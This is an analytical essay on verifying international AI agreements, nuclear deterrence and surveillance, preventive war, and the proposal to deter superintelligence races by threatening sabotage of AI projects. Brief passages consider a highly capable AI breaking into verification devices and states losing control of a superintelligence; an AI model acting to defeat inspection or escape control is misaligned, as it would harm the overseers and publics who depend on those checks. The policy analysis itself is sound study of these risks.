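*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three verification tasks: locating computing hardware, confirming that known hardware isn't being used for a large training run, and checking that safety evaluation results come from the model in question. Locating hardware need not reveal anything about the programs that run on it, but the other two tasks bring inspectors much closer to a developer's secrets.

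### Revealing only a verdict

The most direct way to weaken the trade-off is to design an inspection that reveals only whether B is complying. In the model, this raises τo while keeping WoA close to what A could expect if B were closed. If such a method cut A's gain in the severe example from 0.4 to 0.1 for each 10 points of detection, any detection rate between about 23 and 76 per cent would support a deal, whereas no rate did before.

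A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of these methods, describes a physical version for nuclear warheads. A state wants to show that an object it is about to dismantle is the same as a reference warhead, without revealing the design of either. It exposes two films with the negative of the warhead's X-ray-like image and seals them in boxes. Radiation then passes through the two objects onto the films. If an object matches the negative, its image and the negative cancel out to a flat grey, which reveals nothing to the inspector about the shape inside.

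The state might try to cheat by preparing one film with the negative of a fake. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) builds on a protocol by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston that guards against this. The inspector decides at random which film goes with which object, so the cheating goes undetected at most half the time. Over ten independent rounds, the chance that it goes undetected falls below one in a thousand.

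This makes one kind of violation very hard to hide, but it doesn't reveal warheads that the state never declared. It also requires a genuine warhead as the reference object, and the inspector might have to pick it at random from missiles already in service.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies similar ideas to records of where warheads are. Each side publishes a cryptographic commitment, a sealed version of its records that nobody else can read and the owner cannot change later. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the sealed records comply with the treaty without opening them. This protects B, because a list of warhead locations would be very useful to an attacker. But a sealed record can still be false, so detection improves only if inspectors can also ask to open a few entries and visit the sites.

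Such arrangements are a form of structured transparency, which means deciding in advance who may learn what from a body of data and building the system so that they learn only that. The verdicts also need limits, because twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of about a million. An inspector free to choose the questions might therefore reconstruct much of what the system was supposed to hide.

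*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers confidential computing promising for AI agreements. A processor runs a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read, and signs a statement of what it ran. An inspector could check the statement without seeing the model. Zero-knowledge proofs could do a similar job with less trust in the hardware, but as of early 2025 they required enormously more computation and did not hide a model's architecture. The surplus S would shrink because of the extra computation. Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring as free because inspectors usually cost little compared with weapons, but they note that a high enough cost could make a deal not worthwhile.

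*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. If each layer had only a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, together they would have about a 47 per cent chance of catching it. That would be well above the 21 per cent that the example required when inspections revealed nothing else. But the layers may not fail independently, because a state skilled enough to defeat the chips may also know how to silence its employees.

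### Who can trust the device

A device that reveals only a verdict moves the problem of trust from the inspectors to the device. The inspecting side must trust it to report a violation, and the inspected side must trust it to report nothing else. These demands conflict because the easiest way to check a device is to open it, and after an inspection it may hold the secrets it was meant to protect.

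The scanner used under the missile treaty shows the difficulty. The United States built it, and American experts had to explain to their Soviet counterparts how it worked. After the treaty took effect, the Soviet side complained that the scanner was collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. The extra centimetres mattered because the scanner also imaged missiles that the treaty permitted.

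Random selection can help inspectors detect tampering. Suppose the inspected state builds ten copies of a device, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If taking a copy apart always reveals tampering, a state that rigs one copy has a 10 per cent chance of getting it used, and a state that rigs more than one is certain to be caught. The protection depends on how well the inspectors can examine the copies, though, and a modern chip is much harder to examine than a sheet of film.

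The warhead protocol combines two cryptographic hash functions (methods for turning a record into a short fingerprint), one of which is the Russian standard, GOST. Each side can trust the result as long as it trusts its own function. A similar arrangement is harder for confidential computing, which depends on the company that designed the processor and controls its signing keys. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would have to trust its rival's companies.

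The two sides could ask a third party to run the inspections and report only violations. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would in principle remove the trade-off, but a state might suspect the inspectorate of taking sides or letting in an enemy's spies, and Iraq had good reason to suspect this. Egel and Vaynman add that an inspectorate must be good at both detecting violations and guarding secrets, and a state could reasonably trust it to do only one. An AI inspector that examined everything, reported a verdict and then erased the data it had collected might do both. But each side would first have to verify which program was running, and actors that can read each other's code face their own disclosure problem.

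More capable AI could also make a level of openness unsafe after both sides had agreed to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whether highly capable AI would make verification mechanisms ineffective. Such a system might break into a device, but it might also infer more from the readings that an agreement allows. WoA would then rise even though the inspections had not changed.

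If AI improved national surveillance enough, τc would pass the threshold without inspectors, and B could no longer prevent a deal by refusing to admit them. But A would then have the military benefits of surveillance with or without an agreement, and B would get a smaller share of any settlement unless it found other ways to conceal or protect its forces.

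## Finding weapons and blocking attacks

A satellite that photographs nuclear missile launchers can warn of an attack by showing that their crews are preparing to fire. It also shows where the launchers are, and an enemy that knew where all of them were might destroy them before they could be used to retaliate. Surveillance therefore has opposite effects on nuclear deterrence.

A second-strike force consists of weapons that a state expects to survive an enemy's first attack and can use to hit back. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write about AI and nuclear strategy, described three ways to defeat such a force. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. If nobody can do any of these, even a much weaker state can limit what its rivals do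 to it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy pointed out that Russia can still raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough.

### The chance that one missile gets through

Suppose a state has 20 launchers with one missile each. An attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability q, and its defences intercept each surviving missile with probability r. Any one missile then gets through with probability (1 − q)(1 − r), and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

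1 − [1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)]^20.

| Launchers destroyed (q) | Surviving missiles intercepted (r) | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 2 | 88% |
| 99% | 0% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.02 | 2% |

As with inspections, even a small chance of punishment can deter. A 2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough if the attacker would lose at least 50 times what it stands to gain. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes optimists who take roughly this view, arguing that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

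The state could also build more launchers. At q = 0.99, it would need about 210 to restore an 88 per cent chance of retaliating, and if the attacker could also intercept 90 per cent of missiles, it would need about 2,100. Putting many warheads on one vehicle helps more against interceptors. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine escaped and fired them all, a defence that stopped 90 per cent would still let about 20 through.

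Interceptors are most effective against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles. With r = 0.9, a full salvo of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one missile through, but if the attacker has first destroyed 90 per cent of the launchers, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A country whose interceptors guard its cities may therefore be tempted to strike first, even if they could not stop a full attack. Interceptors that guard the launchers themselves make retaliation more likely, because they lower q.

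The formula assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently of the others. If all 20 launchers rely on one communications network, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling it, each launcher still has a 10 per cent chance of being able to fire. But the chance of any retaliation falls from 88 to 10 per cent, because the launchers now fail together. The United States spreads its warheads among silos, submarines and bombers partly so that no single discovery exposes them all.

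Failures with a common cause also endanger the attacker. An attacker that believes q is 0.999 expects a 2 per cent chance of retaliation, even without interceptors. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an unknown type of decoy has fooled its sensors and q is really 0.5, the chance of retaliation rises to about 7 per cent. Most of that comes from cases in which around ten missiles survive. Pushing its estimate of q even closer to 1 would not reduce the risk from such decoys.

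### Fear of surprise attack

Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may think the same of him, which is another reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The survivability calculation shows when such fear is dangerous. Suppose A loses 100 if even one nuclear missile hits it, and gains nothing from a war. Let s be A's estimate of the chance that B is about to attack, and let P be the chance that at least one of B's missiles gets through if A attacks first. On average, A loses 100 × s by waiting and 100 × P by striking, so it strikes if s is greater than P. This threshold is 88 per cent if B's force is hard to destroy, but only 2 per cent if it is as vulnerable as in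 the last row of the table.

When both forces are that vulnerable, each side's suspicion can increase the other's. Suppose each side thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other simply wants a war. That alone is not enough to make either side strike. But if A also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B's suspicion has risen above 2 per cent, the threshold for striking, A's estimate of the chance of an attack rises to about 6 per cent, and A strikes. B can reason in the same way. If both thresholds were 88 per cent, these doubts would be too small to make either side strike.

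If only B's force is vulnerable, A would strike on slight suspicion and B would know it. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the worry that smaller nuclear states in this position have incentives to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose the ability to fire.

The size of the loss has no effect on these thresholds, since A loses 100 whether B's missiles arrive first or in retaliation. More destructive weapons on both sides would therefore not make A any more willing to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds a similar result in a model of a race to deploy human-level AI, where a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it. Losses that fall only on the side that strikes first do raise the threshold. If A also lost 30 from other countries' reaction to its first strike, its threshold would rise from 2 to 32 per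 cent.

Surveillance can lower both s and P. If A can see that B's crews are in their barracks, it has less reason to suspect an attack. Suppose better surveillance cuts P from 88 to 2 per cent and s from 10 to 1 per cent. A still waits, but by a much smaller margin. If s falls only to 5 per cent, A strikes, even though it is less suspicious than before.

Warning can also raise P, because a state that sees an attack coming can fire before the enemy's missiles land. If B has a 50 per cent chance of getting enough warning to launch all 20 missiles, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 2 to about 45 per cent. But a false alarm could then start a war. If B had a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of an accidental war over fifty years would be about 5 per cent.

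### Countermeasures and hide-and-seek

So far q has been a fixed number, but a state that learns its launchers are vulnerable will try to protect them. A countermeasure is an action that weakens an attack or defeats surveillance. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists hardening, concealment and redundancy as three traditional ways to protect an arsenal.

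Hardening means putting missiles in reinforced silos. In 1985, according to the brief, a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying one. By 2017, better guidance had raised that to about 90 per cent. If each warhead's success were independent, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads per silo in 1985 for a 99 per cent chance of destroying it, and two by 2017. Using 49 would also have been difficult, because nuclear explosions can destroy other warheads arriving at the same target. Jan Ludvik, who reviewed the article, explains that Lieber and Press expect accurate weapons to avoid this problem, which arises when a warhead misses and gets in the way of the next.

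Even so, redundancy helps the attacker. If two warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos, two silos would survive on average, and the chance that at least one survived would be 87 per cent. Four warheads per silo would cut that chance to 2 per cent, but only if the warheads failed independently.

A mobile launcher is hard to hit because the attacker's information about its location goes out of date. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can move 30 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight. To hit it, the attacker must either track it continuously and redirect the missile in flight, or have weapons much closer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the Belfer Center brief argues that radar satellites, drones and faster data links have since made such searches easier.

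In a simple game, a state hides a launcher either in a forest or on farmland, and the attacker has time to search only one of them. If the launcher is there, a search finds it 40 per cent of the time in the forest and 80 per cent of the time on farmland. If the state always used the forest, the attacker would always search there and find the launcher 40 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the state uses the forest two thirds of the time, the attacker searches it two thirds of the time, and the attacker finds the launcher about 27 per cent of the time. With any number of hiding places and one search, the attacker's equilibrium chance of finding the launcher is 1 divided by the sum of 1/a over all the places, where a is the chance that a search of a place finds a launcher hidden there.

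If a better sensor raises the success rate in the forest to 80 per cent, the attacker finds the launcher 40 per cent of the time. If the state responds by opening up a second stretch of farmland, the figure drops back to 27 per cent. Even with a perfect sensor, the attacker would find the launcher only a third of the time if it could still search just one of the three places. An attacker that could search all three at once with perfect sensors would always find it. Near-perfect surveillance therefore requires wide coverage as well as accurate sensors.

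Decoys force the attacker to sort real targets from false ones. If a state deploys 180 convincing decoys alongside its 20 launchers, the attacker has 200 targets to hit. A sensor that recognises 95 per cent of the decoys cuts the list to 29. But if it also mistakes 2 per cent of real launchers for decoys, the list has a 33 per cent chance of missing at least one launcher. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, describes a similar trade-off in sonar. An operator who wants to catch fainter sounds must accept more false alarms, so better signal processing cannot fully compensate for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean.

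The hiding side can also attack the sensors. Some analysts think it is impractical to defend satellites against a capable enemy such as China. Burdette (2025) replies that they focus too much on individual satellites and not enough on whether a whole constellation can keep working after losing some of them. A large constellation that is hard to blind protects a state's warning of an attack, but also its ability to find its enemy's launchers.

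### When to reveal what you can find

A state that can track its rival's weapons cannot deter anyone with that ability while it stays secret, but proving it may let the rival find a countermeasure. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it by other means and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

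A hypothetical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a secret tracking method would be worth 100 in a war, the chance of war is 10 per cent, and a rival that learned of the method would have an 80 per cent chance of defeating it. The expected loss from revealing the method is then 8, so the state should reveal it only for a larger political gain. The expected loss falls to 2 if either the state has a second method worth 75 to fall back on, or the rival is slow-moving and has only a 20 per cent chance of defeating the first.

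The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) recounts that a spy ring eventually gave the secret away and the Soviets made their submarines quieter. It took the United States years to recover some of its ability to track them. According to the National Academies' *Tactical Oceanography Symposium*, the engineering the Soviets needed was straightforward but costly.

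In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Green and Long suggest that losing this source of intelligence was acceptable because the United States had other ways to listen, and because the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

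Deception can let a state reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. The United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth, though this could also be because the problem was hard. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that secrecy has a military drawback, because forces that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

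Secret surveillance also makes bargaining harder. If A can find B's submarines without B knowing, A could lose that advantage by revealing it. Japan was in much the same position before the war of 1904.

### Whether AI could find everything

Lieber and Press made their case before the recent advances in AI, and much of the dispute was about submarines. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) replied in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) noted that secrecy had forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about Soviet submarines. He also pointed out that they had analyzed mobile launchers on North Korea's roads, and had conceded in a footnote that the results did not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Their evidence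 is strongest for silos and for small countries with few places to hide.

Winter-Levy described how AI might find submarines by combining faint readings from sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and satellite radar that might detect a submarine's wake. Fleets of underwater drones could add more data, and AI might also break into the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines.

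He doubted that this would work reliably. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide with one another. The area to search is tens of millions of square miles, and underwater drones have limited endurance. An enemy could also sabotage sensors near its coast, jam them, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

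Stefanick argues that the new sensors will probably protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. Russia and China keep theirs in waters close to home, known as bastions, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can defend them. Sensors are easier to install and maintain there than across a distant ocean, so the defender is likely to benefit first. Defending the bastions ties down ships that those navies could use elsewhere. The United States instead relies on the size of the open ocean to hide its submarines, so it doesn't need to assign large forces to guard them. Stefanick expects all three countries to keep reliable second-strike forces at sea for at least the next 20 years.

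Lalwani's argument assumes that the two sides' technology will improve roughly in parallel. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could upset the balance. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance could change his conclusion. They therefore disagree mainly about whether one side could get so far ahead that its rival would have no time to respond. The history of submarine quieting suggests that, if progress is gradual, countermeasures can catch up once the hiding side knows it has a problem.

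The Belfer Center brief says that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. A country's submarines could again become vulnerable for a time without that country noticing. To exploit this in a disarming strike, an attacker would also have to deal with land-based missiles and aircraft at the same moment. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, conclude that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before a state could reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level.

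Leaders would also have to trust the result. Lalwani asks whether an American president would act on an AI system's claim to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. The earlier calculation suggests caution would be reasonable, because even a 5 per cent chance of a hidden error in the system could matter more than all the expected individual misses. An attack on command networks might need less information about each weapon's location, but it would depend just as much on one method working everywhere.

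Small nuclear powers have long been vulnerable to attacks on their arsenals. Ludvik observes that several stronger states have considered destroying a weaker rival's arsenal in a crisis, but none has done so. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography. AI could make such a strike more likely to succeed without removing these restraints. But we cannot infer from these cases how leaders would behave if they were almost certain of success.

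### Reconnaissance satellites and war

The best statistical evidence on surveillance and war concerns reconnaissance satellites, a much weaker technology than near-perfect surveillance. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied high-casualty militarised disputes between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. These disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that the protection satellites give their owners holds up after accounting for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

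Their explanation is that satellites make it hard to prepare a large attack in secret. A state that can see its neighbours is also less likely to strike first out of fear, which lowers s in the earlier model. Early and Gartzke argue that satellites, unlike most spying, can work in the open. A country can expel a spy it discovers, but it usually can't block a satellite's view without risking war. Both sides can therefore take the satellite's military benefits into account when they bargain.

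This comparison cannot easily isolate the effect of satellites, because few countries had them for most of the period and several of those also had nuclear weapons. No country could use these satellites to find all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. The results support the idea that warning discourages large surprise attacks, but they come from a period when P stayed high for the strongest states. A system that could find every weapon might give even better warning and still make war more likely, and data from 1950 to 2010 cannot rule that out.

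Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that warning can also fail to deter. Shortly before, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that satellites had made the build-up impossible to hide and that the disadvantage of invading without surprise might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They cautioned that satellites could not reveal Russia's intentions. Many observers thought that Putin was bluffing. After the invasion, Early and Gartzke argued in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. They also described how American satellite intelligence helped Ukraine find and destroy Russian armoured columns, which made the invasion less successful.

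## Preventive war and sabotage in a race to superintelligence

Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after it had become more certain of Hitler's aims. In 1938 Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought Germany might be starting to expand eastwards but did not want to jump to conclusions. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that theories based on private information cannot easily explain this, because in them a state that knows exactly what its rival would accept always prefers conceding it to fighting. Powell accepts that uncertainty shaped much of the 1930s, including perhaps German doubts about whether Britain would stand by Poland. But he thinks that some states would fight even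 if they had complete information about each other.

### War between states that can see everything

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. A is strong now, but both sides can see that B is catching up. A's chance of winning is p1 in this period and p2 in every later one, and a war causes A a one-time loss of cA.

If A fights now, it can expect p1/(1 − δ) − cA. If it waits, the most B can give it in this period is the whole prize, worth 1. Suppose that from the next period B concedes only what A could get by fighting then, p2/(1 − δ) − cA. A fights now if

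p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)[1 + (1 − δ)cA].

With δ = 0.9, cA = 1 and p1 = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.11 and a war now is worth 6 to A. If p2 is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.43 and waiting is worth at most 2.8, so A fights. If p2 stays at 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.07 and waiting is worth up to 6.4, so there is peace. A fights if p2 is below about 0.66, so a fall of less than five percentage points from p1 is enough to cause a war.

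If B also loses 1 by fighting, it can expect only 2 from the war. Both sides would prefer a deal that always gives A 70 per cent of the prize, leaving A with 7 and B with 3. But once B has grown stronger, it could expect 6 from a war and would no longer settle for 3. A knows this, so it fights while it still has the advantage. Monitoring cannot prevent this war because neither side is hiding anything. A would have accepted the deal if it had not foreseen B's rise, so better forecasting causes the war here.

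The result depends partly on how much B will offer later. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* starts with a model in which one side makes all the offers and so gives the other only what it could get by fighting. It then gives a more general condition, which allows the rising side to offer everything above its own war value. Under this condition, war is certain if the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the value of the prize minus the total the two sides could get by fighting now. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 8, or 2. B's war value rises from 2 to 6, which is worth 5.4 today, so the shift is 5.4 − 2, or 3.4, and war follows. War becomes unavoidable under this condition once p2 falls below about 0.46.

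If A's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in ten equal steps instead of all at once, A would never fight, because the prize in each period would make up for the four percentage points it was about to lose. B could also prevent war during a sudden shift if it could pay A more than the current prize. In the example, A would need an extra 3.2 immediately. Powell mentions borrowing and foreign aid as possible sources of such payments.

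A sufficiently destructive war is not worth fighting, however fast power shifts. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides are very patient, A fights when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, A fights to prevent a fall of more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys 20 per cent, the fall must be more than 25 points, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough. A state facing a reliable second-strike force would thus start a preventive war only if it expected the fighting to stay limited.

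Powell doubts whether power often shifts as quickly as the condition requires. A state that sees itself falling behind can usually spend more on arms to make up some of the difference. The best statistical support comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. Powell thinks this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions, and he leaves open how often shifting power causes war.

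### When the power shift is a choice

In Powell's model, B's power grows automatically, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If A can see B's decision perfectly, it can threaten to attack if B invests, and this threat keeps the peace. If A can't see it, B may be tempted to build weapons secretly and present A with the finished weapons. Knowing this, A may attack without conclusive evidence that B is building anything.

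Suppose B spends 3 on a weapons programme. If B completes it, B gains 4 and A loses 5. A can stop the programme with a strike, but loses 1 by striking. If A sees B building, it will strike, because losing 1 is better than losing 5. B therefore doesn't build.

If A can't see what B is doing, the two are in effect choosing at the same time, according to a guest post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. If a strike does B the same harm whether or not it is building, both sides have to randomise, as in the inspection game. B builds 20 per cent of the time, which makes A indifferent between striking and waiting, and A strikes 25 per cent of the time, which makes B indifferent between building and not building. Four in five of A's strikes therefore hit B when it isn't building.

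Imperfect monitoring can prevent these mistakes. If A can discover at least a quarter of programmes in time to stop them, B gains nothing from building, even if A never attacks without evidence. The Duck of Minerva post suggests that inspections can also help by making a secret programme more expensive. If hiding from inspectors raised the cost from 3 to more than 4, B would have no reason to build and A would have no reason to strike. This matches a condition in the online appendix to *Known Unknowns*, where Debs and Monteiro (2013) compare the cost of the investment with its discounted gain.

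In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) apply their theory to the American invasion of 2003. The case resembles a mistaken strike in the model, since Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein's fear of the inspectors also shows why the remedy can be hard to apply.

A race to superintelligence could be more like Powell's model or Debs and Monteiro's, depending on where the new power comes from. Starting a huge training run is a decision that a rival could watch for and threaten to punish. But if a country grows stronger because its factories, laboratories and armed forces gradually make better use of AI, no single decision causes the shift in power. A rival would have to threaten most of the economy to stop the shift, and Powell's condition would apply.

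### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can deter a bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If state B built a superintelligence and controlled it, B could dominate its rival, state A. If B lost control of it, A would be in danger anyway. They conclude that A would not wait to see which happened, and that B should expect A to disable the project before it is complete.

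They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as getting insiders to tamper with the training data or hackers to degrade the training process. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

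As a game, MAIM has five steps:

1. B starts a project, and A observes it in time with probability h.
2. A threatens to sabotage the project.
3. B decides whether to continue or stop.
4. If B continues and A has observed the project, A decides whether to carry out its threat.
5. If A sabotages the project, B decides whether to retaliate.

Each side has to anticipate what the other will do. Suppose A would lose 20 if B succeeded, and would also lose 20 if there were retaliation. The table compares three kinds of attack, using invented figures.

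| | Covert sabotage, hard to trace | Covert sabotage, easy to trace | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the project | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Expected loss that A avoids | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Cost of the attack itself | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that B retaliates | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected total cost to A | 5 | 19 | 23 |
| Would A carry out its threat? | Yes | No | No |

Better surveillance therefore has mixed effects on MAIM. It helps A discover B's project, but it also helps B discover who sabotaged it. In this example, A's threat is no longer credible if B can trace the attack and is also willing to retaliate. B might hold back for fear of a larger war, or it might retaliate anyway to discourage further sabotage.

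Even if A is certain to carry out its threat, B may not stop. An attacker would lose far more from nuclear retaliation than it could gain by attacking, whereas a state whose AI project fails may lose only what it spent. Suppose the project costs B 2 units and success is worth 10. If A detects the project with probability h and sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, continuing is worth (1 − 0.9h) × 10 − 2, so B stops only if h is at least about 89 per cent. If success is worth more than 20, even perfect monitoring will not deter B, because a 10 per cent chance of success is worth more than the project costs. B could also try again after each failure, and five attempts would give it a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once even if A detected them all.

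A larger prize therefore makes MAIM harder to sustain, although the size of the prize is also why A wants to act. Threats at the top of the ladder could solve this problem by adding a penalty. If success were worth 50, A could deter B under perfect monitoring by also threatening something else that B values at 3 or more. But A would have to be willing to carry out this threat too, and it would bring a greater risk of war.

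### What could make the threat fail

MAIM requires A to know what B is doing, but a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what is running inside. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI developers is easy, because at most companies a spy would need only one previously unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. They also argue that A can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a facility is complying.

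These answers are stronger for large projects at ordinary companies than for a secret government programme. Rapid progress would also make it harder to discover a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely, and suggest that even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. A two-month delay in discovering such a project would then allow as much progress as 20 months at the old pace. In the game, this could lower h, the chance of discovering the project while there is still time to stop it, even if A's spies were as good as before.

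B also cannot be sure how far it could go before A would act. Companies improve their AI systems all the time, and no obvious event separates a better commercial product from a bid for dominance. Suppose B can stop at any level of capability from 0 to 100. It gains an amount equal to that level if A tolerates it and nothing if A sabotages the project. If B thinks A's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 100, it does best to stop at 50, with a 38 per cent chance of provoking sabotage. If A can convince B that the limit is at least 50, B still stops at 50 but no longer risks sabotage.

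Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the escalation ladder and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The ladder lists what A might do but doesn't specify the level of capability at which A would do it. A precise limit would fill that gap, but B could then advance right up to it and be better placed to cross it quickly.

Covert sabotage might stop working if B screened its employees, disconnected its computers from the internet and guarded its power supply. A would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing, and in the table it does nothing. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends tighter security at AI developers to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but some of the same measures would keep out a rival's saboteurs.

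The proposal answers this in several ways. States could develop a wider range of cyberattacks so that they would not have to use missiles. If they did, current defences could not protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and A could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. This makes a good case that B cannot make its project invulnerable, but it doesn't show that A would dare to bomb a nuclear-armed rival, and the threat is credible only if A is willing to do so.

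They also propose building data centres far from cities, which would reduce the number of people a strike might kill. The lower death toll would make A's threat more believable, but it would also make an unnecessary strike more tempting.

A sabotage campaign could also cause a conflict by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes a cyberattack easier to disguise. But sabotage cannot deter B if B blames the failure on bad luck, and B may mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Suppose 20 per cent of large training runs fail on their own and A sabotages 5 per cent of all runs, always successfully. A would then be responsible for about 21 per cent of failures. If B retaliated after every failure, it would be wrong almost four times out of five.

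A direct channel between governments for reporting AI incidents could help here if they used it to exchange evidence. B would learn very little from a simple denial, since a guilty government would also deny the attack and, as the Hugging Face intrusion suggests, even an honest denial might be wrong. Technical records that both sides could check would be more useful, although they might also reveal how a system worked.

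Finally, A has to keep watching and threatening for as long as B could start a project. Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which a state attacks because it would lose more from permanent deterrence than from trying to eliminate the threat. If surveillance and sabotage reduce A's payoff by 0.3 in every period, its total discounted loss at δ = 0.9 is 3. A would do better to fight a war that reduced its payoff by 2 and ended the threat for good. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades and hope it will encourage states to accept verification. MAIM would then gain time for an agreement.

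### When catastrophe would hit both sides

Tan argues that, without a threat of sabotage, the danger of losing control of a superintelligence may not make states more cautious, because the catastrophe would hit a state whether or not it had built the system.

In Tan's model, the first of two states to deploy human-level AI pays I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a benefit of V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs are

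Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it does not affect which role a state prefers. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

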